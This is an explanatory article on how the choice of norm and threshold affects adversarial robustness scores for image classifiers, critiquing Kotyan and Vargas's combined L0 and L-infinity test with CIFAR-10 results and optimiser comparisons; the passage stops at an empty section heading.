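# Choosing Norms and Thresholds for Adversarial Robustness Tests, and Whether Combining L0 and L-infinity Biases the Result

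## What does a robustness score measure?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as cat, ship and truck. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such alterations. Security is the obvious reason to measure it, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two others that apply even without a real attacker: finding worst-case failures that random testing would miss, and measuring how far machine perception is from human perception.

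To score robustness, a tester runs an attack on each picture in a set and counts how many the classifier still gets right. An attack is a search for an alteration that makes the classifier fail. The alteration must be limited, because an unlimited attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship. A norm measures the size of the alteration, and a threshold sets the largest size allowed. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) proposed a standard pair of tests for every model, one using the L0 norm and one using L-infinity, each at thresholds 1, 3, 5 and 10. Whether such a pair treats models fairly depends on how the norm and the threshold affect the score.

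### Four ways to measure a change

Much of the research in this field uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), which makes 3,072 values per picture. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

Write x for the original list of numbers and x′ for the altered one. The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, again a list of n = 3,072 numbers. The four usual norms are:

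- L0: the number of entries of δ that are not zero
- L1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L-infinity: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L1 and L2 norms are given by the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p equal to 1 and 2, and L-infinity is its limit as p goes to infinity. L0, the number of changed entries, is called a norm only by convention, because doubling every change would double a true norm but doesn't affect L0.

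Suppose an attack alters two pixels. In one it raises red by 3 levels and lowers green by 4, and in the other it raises blue by 12. Then L0 is 3, L1 is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19, L2 is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and L-infinity is 12. On the 0-to-1 scale the last three become 0.075, 0.051 and 0.047, while L0 is still 3. A threshold on any of those three is therefore close to useless without a unit. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count switching a grey pixel from fully on to fully off as 1.0, not 255. Kotyan and Vargas work in levels, so their L-infinity threshold of 10 is 10/255, or about 0.039, in the units of most other papers.

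L0 is also easy to misread, because it can count either entries or pixels. The perturbation above changes three entries but only two pixels. Carlini and Wagner define L0 over entries but describe it as the number of altered pixels. They explain in a footnote that they count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, because they see no meaning in an attacker who can change one colour plane but not another. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also counts pixels, as does the L0 attack of Kotyan and Vargas, which picks two position values and three colour values for every pixel it alters. *σ-zero* (2024) counts non-zero components instead.

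A threshold of 24 allows changes to as many as 72 colour values under the pixel count, but only 24 under the component count. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call these two threat models "not directly comparable", and they ran their attack under both on two CIFAR-10 models. On a model trained to resist L2 perturbations, the error under attack was 85.7% at 24 pixels and 63.4% at 24 colour values. On a model trained to resist L1 perturbations, it was 81.0% and 38.3%. The gap between the models is less than five points when pixels are counted and 25 points when colour values are counted, but a table that didn't specify the count could label both results "L0, threshold 24".

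### From attacked pictures to a percentage

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it using δ*, the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel a given image. Robust accuracy at threshold ε is the share of images for which the size of δ* is greater than ε. If the classifier mislabels an unperturbed image, δ* is zero, so the image counts as an error at every threshold. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε, and a single published score is one point on it. Some papers instead report robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy.

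Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Croce and colleagues compute it only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which is sensible because it avoids counting the model's existing errors as attack successes. Kotyan and Vargas report success rates under the name "adversarial accuracy", so a high figure in their tables means a weak model.

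Success rate and robust accuracy can rank two models differently, even with the same attack and threshold. Say model A labels 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of 45%. Model B labels 80% correctly and the attack succeeds on 45% of those, which leaves 44%. B is more robust by success rate, but A is more robust by robust accuracy. The rankings differ because success rate leaves out the images a model mislabels without an attack, and B mislabels more of them.

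### Why the score is only an upper bound

Finding δ* exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size. An attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, but the smallest such perturbation may be much smaller. If the attack finds none within the threshold, the tester counts the image as safe, even though a better search might have found one. Because the errors an attack finds are real but it can miss others, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images.

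The same experiment by Croce and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They attacked the same L2-trained model at the same threshold, 24 pixels, with three different algorithms. Converted from error to robust accuracy, the results were 40.7% with CornerSearch, 31.3% with PGD0, and 14.3% with their own attack. The lowest figure is the best estimate of the three, and a better attack could lower it further.

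A lower bound needs a proof that no perturbation within the threshold causes an error. Carlini and Wagner call this approach sound but substantially harder to implement. Researchers have since built certified defences, which are models designed to make such proofs feasible, but according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), these models were still less robust than those produced by adversarial training, the best uncertified method. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a typical proof covers a specific set of images and gives no assurance about other images.

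### What the attacker knows, and how defenders use attacks

A white-box attack has complete knowledge of the model, so it can compute gradients, which show, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a small increase would push the classifier towards an error or away from one. A black-box attack can only submit pictures and observe the output, which is either a score for each class or just the chosen label. The black-box attack in *Sparse-RS* swaps some of the altered pixels for others at random and keeps the swap if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. Kotyan and Vargas chose black-box attacks for both halves of their test so that it would also apply to classifiers without usable gradients.

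A white-box attack should be stronger than a black-box one because it uses more information about the model. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Such a result is weaker evidence of masking under L0 than under L-infinity, because choosing which few pixels to alter is a combinatorial problem that gradient methods handle badly. In the comparison above, a black-box attack beat PGD0, which is white-box.

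Attacks are also the raw material of the standard defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of Loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model f, y is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation for each training image, and the outer step adjusts the model to do better on it. Solving the inner step exactly is prohibitively hard, so trainers approximate it with an attack, and the method therefore comes with no guarantee. Trainers must also decide which δ to allow, usually by fixing one norm and one threshold, and they train the model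 only against those perturbations.

### Threat models and customary thresholds

Carlini and colleagues require any claim that a classifier is robust to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals (any error at all, or one particular wrong class), knowledge (white-box or black-box) and capabilities (for image tests, mostly the norm and the threshold). Without one, they argue, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. To refute a claim, an attack must also stay within the defender's threat model. If a defender claims robustness to L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small L-infinity size may be informative, but it refutes the claim only if its L2 size is also at most 1.5.

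Many papers reuse thresholds from other work instead of choosing their own. Scionis and colleagues list the reference values for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard tool for measuring robust accuracy. The second-to-last column covers ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes and pictures that researchers commonly resize to 224 by 224 pixels. The last column gives the two-pixel perturbation from above. All values are on the 0-to-1 scale.

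| Norm | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet threshold | Two-pixel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12 | 40 | 0.075 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.051 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 (0.031) | 4/255 (0.016) | 12/255 (0.047) |

AutoAttack has no L0 baseline in this comparison, so the L0 row is missing. The example is far inside the L1 and L2 limits for CIFAR-10 but outside the L-infinity limit, because one blue value changed by 12 levels and the limit is 8. A model that fails on this image would lose a point in the L1 and L2 tests but not in the L-infinity test.

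These numbers are conventions. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) knew of no reasons anyone had given for the thresholds that had become standard in the literature. The 255 in 8/255 comes from the 256 levels of an 8-bit colour channel, but the 8 is harder to account for. A shared convention lets people compare results across papers, but it gives no grounds for thinking that 8 levels of colour and an L2 distance of 0.5 are equally severe, or that either marks a natural border between small and large changes.

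### Three ways a test can mislead

The choice of test can make a robustness score too high or too low, rank models in the wrong order, or lead people to draw conclusions about perturbations that nobody tested. These errors should be distinguished because they need different remedies.

A score's level is wrong when the attack is too weak. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, and all three succeeded on 100% of images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents new attacks on thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in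 a much more recent defence. The remedy is a stronger attack at the same norm and threshold. The ranking of models would still be correct if a weak attack fell short by the same amount on every model, but nobody can count on that.

A test can rank models wrongly even when the attack is good. Risse and colleagues compared several CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity. At a threshold of 1/255, a model from adversarial training had a robust error of 38%, against 43% for a model trained with a different method, called a robust loss. At 8/255 the order reversed, with errors of 92% and 73%. Both pairs of figures may be accurate, but neither gives the order of the two models in general. A stronger attack wouldn't fix this, because which model is more robust depends on the threshold.

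The stretched conclusion is probably the easiest of the three to draw without noticing. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a model trained against L-infinity perturbations and measured a robust accuracy of 66.5% at the reference threshold for L-infinity, but only 9.1% at the one for L1. A model trained against L1 perturbations scored 35.5% for L-infinity and 52.0% for L1. Someone who saw only the L-infinity figures would choose the first model, which would be the worse choice against an attacker who makes a few large changes. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also reports that classifiers adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations are not robust to sparse ones. An evaluator can avoid this error by testing the other norm or making a narrower claim.

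All norm-bounded tests have the same weakness, since real attackers do not measure their changes in L2. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but they hold that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against a realistic attacker.

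## What is the combined L0 and L-infinity test, and what did it report?

Kotyan and Vargas posted their proposal as a preprint in 2019 and published it in PLOS ONE in April 2022. They wanted a test that someone could run without deep knowledge of adversarial machine learning and that would compare very different classifiers fairly. They began with four faults in existing evaluations, and each feature of the test addresses one or two of them.

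### Four faults in existing evaluations

Model dependence means that most attacks rely on the model's internals. This prevents a comparison between, for example, an ordinary neural network and a hybrid that classifies partly by logical rules. Using only black-box attacks removes most of the dependence, but the two attacks still need a probability for the correct class. If a classifier returns only a label, the search has no probability to guide it. Some other black-box attacks need only the label. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes such attacks among the eleven it runs, and its models include a support vector machine, which isn't a neural network.

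The paper calls an evaluation insufficient when it uses too few kinds of attack, or the wrong ones. Each attack has its own bias, which depends heavily on its norm, but running every attack under every norm would make the test impractical. The paper aims for a small but sufficient set, and settles on one attack under L0 and one under L-infinity. Of the 33 earlier works whose norms it lists, only two, one of them by Carlini and Wagner, combine L0 with L-infinity.

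False adversarial samples are altered pictures that even a person can no longer recognise. Misclassifying one is little evidence of a weakness in the classifier, and a tester has to look at the pictures to find them. The choice of norms is also meant to address this problem. L0 and L-infinity restrict how a change is spread over the picture, whereas L1 and L2 limit only the total amount of change, which the authors consider insufficient.

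The last fault, perturbation-dependent results, comes from the choice of threshold. Attack success rates rise with the threshold, and faster for some models than for others. Comparing one model at a small threshold with another at a large one is therefore unfair, and even a comparison at one shared threshold can hide how the models compare at other thresholds. To address this, the combined test uses several fixed thresholds and compares models only at the same one.

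### How the two attacks search

Both attacks solve the same problem under different limits:

minimise P(correct class | x + δ) over δ, subject to size(δ) ≤ th

Here x is the original picture, δ the perturbation, P the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and th the threshold. One attack measures the size of δ with L0 and the other with L-infinity. An attack succeeds once another class has a higher probability than the correct one. Newer attacks, such as the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), often minimise the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class instead, as *Sparse-RS* does.

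Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced the One-Pixel Attack in 2017, which changes a single pixel to any colour. The Few-Pixel Attack extends it to more pixels. Each pixel has two position values and three colour values, so the attack searches over 5 numbers at a threshold of one pixel and 50 at a threshold of ten. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also describes the search space as a colour and a position for each of P pixels.

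The list has th entries, each describing one pixel, so the attack changes at most th pixels and stays within the L0 limit. It occasionally changes fewer, because two entries can land on the same pixel. If the search produces a red value of 270, the attack clips it to 255. If it produces column 33 in an image whose columns run from 0 to 31, the attack wraps it round to column 1.

The Threshold Attack searches over all 3,072 colour values at once, and each value may move up or down by at most th levels. At th = 10, a value of 120 can end anywhere from 110 to 130. A value of 250 can end only between 240 and 255, because 255 is the highest valid colour value. If the search produces a value outside its range, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed value.

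These search problems differ greatly in size. With 256 levels per colour channel, a single pixel can change in about 17 billion ways (1,024 positions times 256³ colours). Moving each of the image's 3,072 values up one level, down one level or not at all gives 3^3072 possibilities, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

Both attacks use the same optimiser, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, submits the altered pictures to the model and records the probability of the correct class for each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest probabilities, and repeats. The initial spread is 31.75 for the Few-Pixel Attack and th/4 (2.5 levels at th = 10) for the Threshold Attack. The L0 search may evaluate 40,000 candidates and the L-infinity search 39,200, although the L0 search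 has at most 50 unknowns and the L-infinity search has 3,072.

Kotyan and Vargas chose CMA-ES after comparing it with differential evolution on two networks. The original One-Pixel Attack uses differential evolution, which is still the most common optimiser in research on the attack, as Morshed, Islam and colleagues found in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026). The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still includes both halves of the test, as PixelAttack and ThresholdAttack. Its default optimiser is CMA-ES for ThresholdAttack but differential evolution for PixelAttack, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the settings.

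### Robustness levels

The test uses four thresholds (1, 3, 5 and 10), called robustness levels. Both attacks are run on each model at every level, which gives eight success rates per model. A classifier passes a level if the attack succeeds on none of the images, and is then labelled, for example, "3-pixel-safe" for the Few-Pixel Attack or "3-threshold-safe" for the Threshold Attack.

"3-pixel-safe" is a strong term for a model on which this particular search, within its budget, found no adversarial examples for the images tried. Using the same level number for both halves of the test also doesn't make them equally severe. At level 5, the L0 half changes five pixels to any colour, while the L-infinity half changes all 3,072 values by up to five levels.

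The same level is also more demanding for some tasks than for others. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* found that one-pixel attacks were the least effective of all, and several models kept a robust accuracy of 100% against them. On CIFAR-10, none of the models Kotyan and Vargas tested was 1-pixel-safe or 1-threshold-safe.

### Results for ten models

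The main experiment used 100 random CIFAR-10 images. Seven of the models are ordinary networks of different designs. ResNet, WideResNet and DenseNet are deep networks with shortcuts between layers, NIN (Network in Network) and AllConv are plainer convolutional networks, and LeNet is a small early one. CapsNet groups its units into "capsules", and how it routes information between them depends on the image.

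The other three are ResNets, each with a different defence. The first was adversarially trained on images from PGD, a gradient attack, under L-infinity. The second uses total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths each picture before classification. The third uses feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in the input. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower figures mean a more robust model.

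| Model | Clean accuracy | L0: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 pixels | L-infinity: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.12 | 11 / 55 / 75 / 94 | 15 / 97 / 98 / 100 |
| DenseNet | 94.54 | 9 / 43 / 66 / 78 | 23 / 68 / 72 / 74 |
| ResNet | 92.67 | 12 / 52 / 73 / 85 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 |
| NIN | 90.87 | 18 / 62 / 81 / 90 | 11 / 86 / 88 / 92 |
| AllConv | 88.46 | 11 / 31 / 57 / 77 | 9 / 70 / 73 / 75 |
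| CapsNet | 79.03 | 21 / 37 / 49 / 57 | 13 / 34 / 72 / 97 |
| LeNet | 73.57 | 58 / 86 / 94 / 99 | 44 / 96 / 100 / 100 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.11 | 22 / 52 / 66 / 86 | 3 / 12 / 25 / 57 |
| ResNet, TVM | 47.55 | 16 / 12 / 20 / 24 | 4 / 4 / 6 / 14 |
| ResNet, feature squeezing | 92.37 | 17 / 49 / 69 / 78 | 26 / 63 / 66 / 74 |

The results for the adversarially trained ResNet are the best evidence for testing both norms. With a limit of three colour levels, adversarial training cut the Threshold Attack's success rate from 71% to 12%. With a limit of three pixels, the Few-Pixel Attack succeeded on 52% of images with or without adversarial training. With a limit of one pixel, it succeeded more often on the trained model (22%) than on the plain one (12%). Testing only L-infinity would therefore show a large gain in robustness that testing only L0 would not.

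The paper attributes this to the training images, which came from an L-infinity attack. It also says the trained model is easier to attack with a few pixels than with small changes everywhere. That claim compares 86% at ten pixels with 57% at ten levels, which means little unless the two limits are equally severe. Comparing the model with the undefended ResNet within each norm doesn't require that assumption, and it leads to the same conclusion about the training.

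CapsNet is the other model whose results differ between the L0 and L-infinity halves of the test. At threshold 10, it is the most robust of the seven architectures under L0, where the attack succeeds on 57% of images, compared with 85% for ResNet. Under L-infinity, the attack succeeds on 97% of images for CapsNet and 83% for ResNet. This reversal occurs only at threshold 10. At thresholds 3 and 5, the attack succeeds less often on CapsNet than on ResNet under both norms.

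CapsNet's L0 row also contains a discrepancy. The paper attributes the whole table to CMA-ES, but these four figures are CapsNet's differential evolution results from the preliminary trial, where CMA-ES gave 20, 39, 40 and 41%. ResNet's L0 row does match its CMA-ES result. The comparison at ten pixels therefore seems to be between 57% for CapsNet under differential evolution and 85% for ResNet under CMA-ES. CapsNet's CMA-ES figure of 41% would put it even further ahead.

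The authors summarise the eight columns by counting how often each architecture has the lowest success rate or comes within five points of it. CapsNet and AllConv each do so five times, and DenseNet, the next best, three times. The count excludes the defences. It is crude, since it treats an architecture six points above the lowest rate the same as one sixty points above, but the authors offer it only as a qualitative measure.

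### Does the norm change the order of the models?

Kotyan and Vargas also varied the threshold up to 127 and used the trapezoidal rule to calculate an area for each architecture. The area is in effect the sum of the thresholds at which the attack succeeds on each image, so here a larger area means a more robust model.

| Model | Area, L0 | Rank, L0 | Area, L-infinity | Rank, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
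| CapsNet | 2493.0 | 1 | 404.5 | 4 |
| AllConv | 1123.5 | 2 | 849.0 | 1 |
| DenseNet | 989.5 | 3 | 696.0 | 2 |
| ResNet | 674.0 | 4 | 575.5 | 3 |
| NIN | 528.0 | 5 | 364.0 | 5 |
| WideResNet | 425.0 | 6 | 141.5 | 6 |
| LeNet | 137.5 | 7 | 104.0 | 7 |

The paper concludes that no network is robust to both attacks, since CapsNet is the most robust under L0 and AllConv is the most robust under L-infinity. However, the six models other than CapsNet rank in the same order under both norms, so the ranking is much more stable than this conclusion suggests.

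Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. CapsNet moves by three places, and AllConv, DenseNet and ResNet by one each, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. With seven models, the correlation is

1 − (6 × 12) / (7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 72/336 ≈ 0.79

The two norms agree on which model is more robust in 18 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models. The other three pairs are CapsNet with AllConv, DenseNet and ResNet. In this experiment, a tester using either attack alone would have ranked the conventional networks correctly by area for both norms. The second norm was worth testing for CapsNet, which has an unusual architecture, and for the adversarially trained ResNet, which is missing from the area table because areas were calculated only for the undefended architectures.

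CapsNet's lead in the L0 column may rest on a few images. The Few-Pixel Attack could not break 12 of the 100 CapsNet images even with 127 pixels. If those images enter the sum at 127 each, they contribute 1,524 of the 2,493 points, or 61%. The paper warns in another context that focusing on breaking every last image can favour models that merely place a few images far from the boundary between classes. The same objection applies to an area that extends to 127 pixels, an eighth of the picture.

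### From success rate to robust accuracy

To turn these success rates into robust accuracy, multiply the clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

This assumes that the success rate covers only images the model had labelled correctly. The TVM results fit this assumption in one respect. Clean errors cannot have counted as successes, because the TVM model mislabels more than half of all clean images, yet the attack's success rate against it at one level is 4%. The clean accuracies come from a larger set than the 100 attacked images, so the converted percentages below are estimates, rounded to whole numbers.

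| Model | L0: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 pixels | L-infinity: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82 / 44 / 25 / 14 | 62 / 27 / 22 / 16 |
| CapsNet | 62 / 50 / 40 / 34 | 69 / 52 / 22 / 2 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 68 / 42 / 30 / 12 | 84 / 77 / 65 / 37 |
| ResNet, TVM | 40 / 42 / 38 / 36 | 46 / 46 / 45 / 41 |

The conversion matters most for TVM. At one level of colour, its attack success rate is 4%, which makes it the second most robust of the ten models by that measure, behind adversarial training at 3%. But its robust accuracy is 46%, which puts it ninth, ahead of only LeNet. The attack rarely succeeds because the model already misclassifies most of the pictures that would have been easy to break. The authors report that they tried many settings and could not raise the clean accuracy above 47.55%. They attribute this to the method, which was designed for ImageNet and scaled badly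 to CIFAR-10's small pictures.

At ten levels, TVM does come first, but only narrowly. Its success rate is 43 points lower than the adversarially trained model's (14% against 57%), but its robust accuracy is only about 3 points higher. At ten pixels, it leads CapsNet by 33 points in success rate but only about 2 in robust accuracy. Kotyan and Vargas noticed the problem and converted this one figure to robust accuracy, getting 35% where the formula gives 36%. They left the rest of the table as success rates.

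TVM's L0 row is also odd because the attack succeeds on 16% of images when it can change one pixel but on only 12% when it can change up to three. Every one-pixel change is also allowed under the three-pixel limit, so a perfect search against a fixed model would succeed at least as often on the same images with the higher limit. Either the search missed some adversarial examples or chance affected the results.

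Converting attack success rates to robust accuracy can also erase a model's lead. At five levels, CapsNet and ResNet both have a robust accuracy of 22%, although the Threshold Attack succeeds on 72% of images for CapsNet and 76% for ResNet. ResNet's higher accuracy on clean images offsets the attack's higher success rate against it. For models with similar clean accuracies, such as ResNet and the version with feature squeezing, the two measures give similar comparisons.

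Later work on pixel attacks tends to report robust accuracy directly, which gives older results a point of comparison. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of three pixel attacks, reduces the robust accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 5.7% at five pixels and 0.1% at ten. The converted figures for the ResNet above are 25% and 14%. The comparison is rough because these older figures come from a different network and a much smaller set of images, but they probably overstate robustness.

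### The authors' conclusions

Kotyan and Vargas conclude that robustness differs significantly between L0 and L-infinity, so an evaluation should include both. The results for adversarial training and CapsNet support this. Kotyan and Vargas add that even on ResNet, where the two attacks have nearly equal success rates at threshold 10, some images are vulnerable to only one of them. The results don't show that the ranking of models generally changes between the two norms. Using both attacks is still justified, because a tester cannot know beforehand whether a new model will behave like AllConv or like CapsNet.

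They also conclude that current models and defences are vulnerable even at low thresholds. All ten models had some failures at the lowest threshold under both norms, and a stronger attack could only find more.

They also conclude that the four levels approximate the full curve fairly and efficiently. The evidence for this is mixed. Ranking the seven architectures by success rate at ten pixels gives the same order as ranking them by L0 area, but CapsNet, which is first by area, is sixth at one pixel. An evaluator who ran all four levels would see this discrepancy, but one who ran only the level that needs the least computation might rank a different architecture first.

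The paper says it is proposing an assessment method, not trying to build the strongest attack. It acknowledges that the test covers only perturbations with a measurable distance from the original, and it names translation and rotation as attacks the test leaves out. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change a large share of its colour values by far more than ten levels, which breaks both limits even if a person would hardly notice the difference.

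## How much of the difference comes from the attacks and the sample?

The Few-Pixel Attack and the Threshold Attack are separate searches, and either can miss adversarial examples. If one breaks fewer images than the other, the model may be better protected against that kind of change, or the search may have missed more adversarial examples. Kotyan and Vargas published figures that help to distinguish these explanations, because they tried two optimisers on both attacks before settling on CMA-ES.

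### Two optimisers, opposite answers

The optimiser they rejected, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate perturbations. To make a new candidate, it takes one member and adds a multiple of the difference between two others. The new candidate stays if it does better than the one it competes with. CMA-ES draws fresh candidates each round instead of keeping such a population.

The trial covered ResNet and CapsNet on 100 random images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and its last two rows show the higher of the two optimisers' rates at each threshold.

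| Model and optimiser | L0: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 pixels | L-infinity: 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, differential evolution | 24 / 70 / 75 / 79 | 5 / 23 / 53 / 82 |
| ResNet, CMA-ES | 12 / 52 / 73 / 85 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 |
| CapsNet, differential evolution | 21 / 37 / 49 / 57 | 11 / 13 / 15 / 23 |
| CapsNet, CMA-ES | 20 / 39 / 40 / 41 | 13 / 34 / 72 / 97 |
| ResNet, higher rate | 24 / 70 / 75 / 85 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 |
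| CapsNet, higher rate | 21 / 39 / 49 / 57 | 13 / 34 / 72 / 97 |

Changing the optimiser reverses which norm has the higher attack success rate in six of eight comparisons (two models at four thresholds). For ResNet at threshold 1, differential evolution succeeds 24% of the time under L0 and 5% under L-infinity, while CMA-ES succeeds 12% of the time under L0 and 33% under L-infinity. For CapsNet at threshold 10, the L0 and L-infinity rates are 57% and 23% with differential evolution, and 41% and 97% with CMA-ES. One pixel and one colour level are not equally severe, so the size of a single gap means little. But the severity stayed the same when the optimiser changed, so it can't explain the reversals.

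CMA-ES beat differential evolution in all eight L-infinity comparisons. Under L0, differential evolution was ahead in six of the eight cells in Kotyan and Vargas's table, one of them by a single point, although they write that the two optimisers had the same number of wins. Using CMA-ES for both norms therefore meant that the L0 attacks used the weaker optimiser in most cells, while the L-infinity attacks always used the stronger one.

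Differential evolution had trouble with L-infinity even though it could evaluate about 307,200 pictures (3,072 candidates over 100 generations), nearly eight times as many as CMA-ES. The authors suggest that some of its variables settled too early. It may also have done worse because it replaced values outside the limit with random values inside the range, whereas CMA-ES moved them back to the limit. An attacker who may change each value by ten levels will often want to use all ten, so the random replacement probably undid useful moves.

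An adversarial example is valid whichever optimiser finds it, so when optimisers give different rates, the higher one is always the better estimate. Using the higher rates, ResNet's L0 and L-infinity results differ by nine points at threshold 1 and by one or two points at thresholds 3, 5 and 10. With CMA-ES alone, they differed by 21 points at threshold 1 and 19 at threshold 3, so the search accounted for much of ResNet's gap. CapsNet's results still differ by 23 points at threshold 5 and 40 at threshold 10.

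The trial also shows that running the same attack on every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. At ten levels, switching from differential evolution to CMA-ES raised the success rate by 74 points on CapsNet and by one point on ResNet. CapsNet would have seemed much more robust than ResNet under differential evolution but less robust under CMA-ES.

### Gradient attacks that should have won

Kotyan and Vargas also ran several established attacks that use the model's gradients. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the allowed range. In this experiment PGD took 20 steps of 2 levels each, within a limit of 8 levels. The table shows success rates in per cent for four undefended networks.

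| Attack and limit | WideResNet | DenseNet | ResNet | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, 8 levels | 69 | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 89 | 52 | 55 | 84 |
| Threshold Attack, 3 levels | 92 | 69 | 74 | 34 |
| Threshold Attack, 5 levels | 95 | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| Threshold Attack, 10 levels | 98 | 78 | 83 | 97 |

On ResNet, the Threshold Attack broke 74% of the images with perturbations of at most three levels, while PGD broke only 55% with up to eight. Any perturbation within three levels is also within eight, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 19% of the images, even though it had more information about the model. Failed PGD runs are therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than the paper's conclusion that the Threshold Attack is more accurate than the older attacks and needs a smaller perturbation.

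Other figures in the same comparison are just as odd. On ResNet, 20 steps of PGD gained only three points over the single step of FGM. DeepFool is a gradient attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it should succeed on nearly every image. It succeeded on only 31% of images for LeNet, the network most vulnerable to the combined test.

The sizes of the perturbations hint at the cause. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an L2 size of 8 × √3072 ≈ 443. On ResNet, the average L2 size was 164.64 for both PGD and the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack with half as many steps. PGD's extra ten steps hardly changed the images, although the perturbations could have been much larger.

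Zero gradients would produce this pattern. When a network assigns a class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes flat. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is only a few levels away. The authors do not identify the cause, and a wrong setting could produce a similar pattern.

Other experiments make it hard to believe that 45% of the images could survive on an undefended ResNet. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and measured a robust error of 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Their network has only two convolutional layers, so this doesn't settle the matter for ResNet. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on two CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained only on L0 perturbations, and both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A model adversarially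 trained on L-infinity perturbations had a robust accuracy of 51.0% in the same experiment.

If undefended networks generally fail completely at 8 levels, the Threshold Attack's success rates at 10 levels are also too low. In the main experiment, it failed on 17% of images for ResNet, 26% for DenseNet and 25% for AllConv. This casts doubt on CapsNet's apparent weakness under L-infinity, where the attack succeeded on 97% of images for CapsNet and 83% for ResNet. Both rates are minimums, but ResNet's could rise much more, and an attack that found every vulnerable image would probably bring both close to 100%.

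CapsNet's fourth place by L-infinity area is doubtful for the same reason. Interpolating between the four published thresholds gives CapsNet an area up to threshold 10 that is about a quarter larger than ResNet's. ResNet's lead in the full area must therefore come from images that the Threshold Attack could not break at threshold 10.

The same doubt applies to the ResNet images that only one of the two attacks broke at threshold 10, about 17% of the total. The two success rates were almost equal, so only the Few-Pixel Attack must have broken roughly half of those images. A better L-infinity search would probably have broken most of that half too.

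The result for adversarial training is more reliable. A stronger attack might raise the success rates on both the plain and the adversarially trained ResNet, but the 51.0% that Scionis and colleagues measured under AutoAttack suggests that adversarial training gives real protection under L-infinity.

### Broken attacks and weak ones

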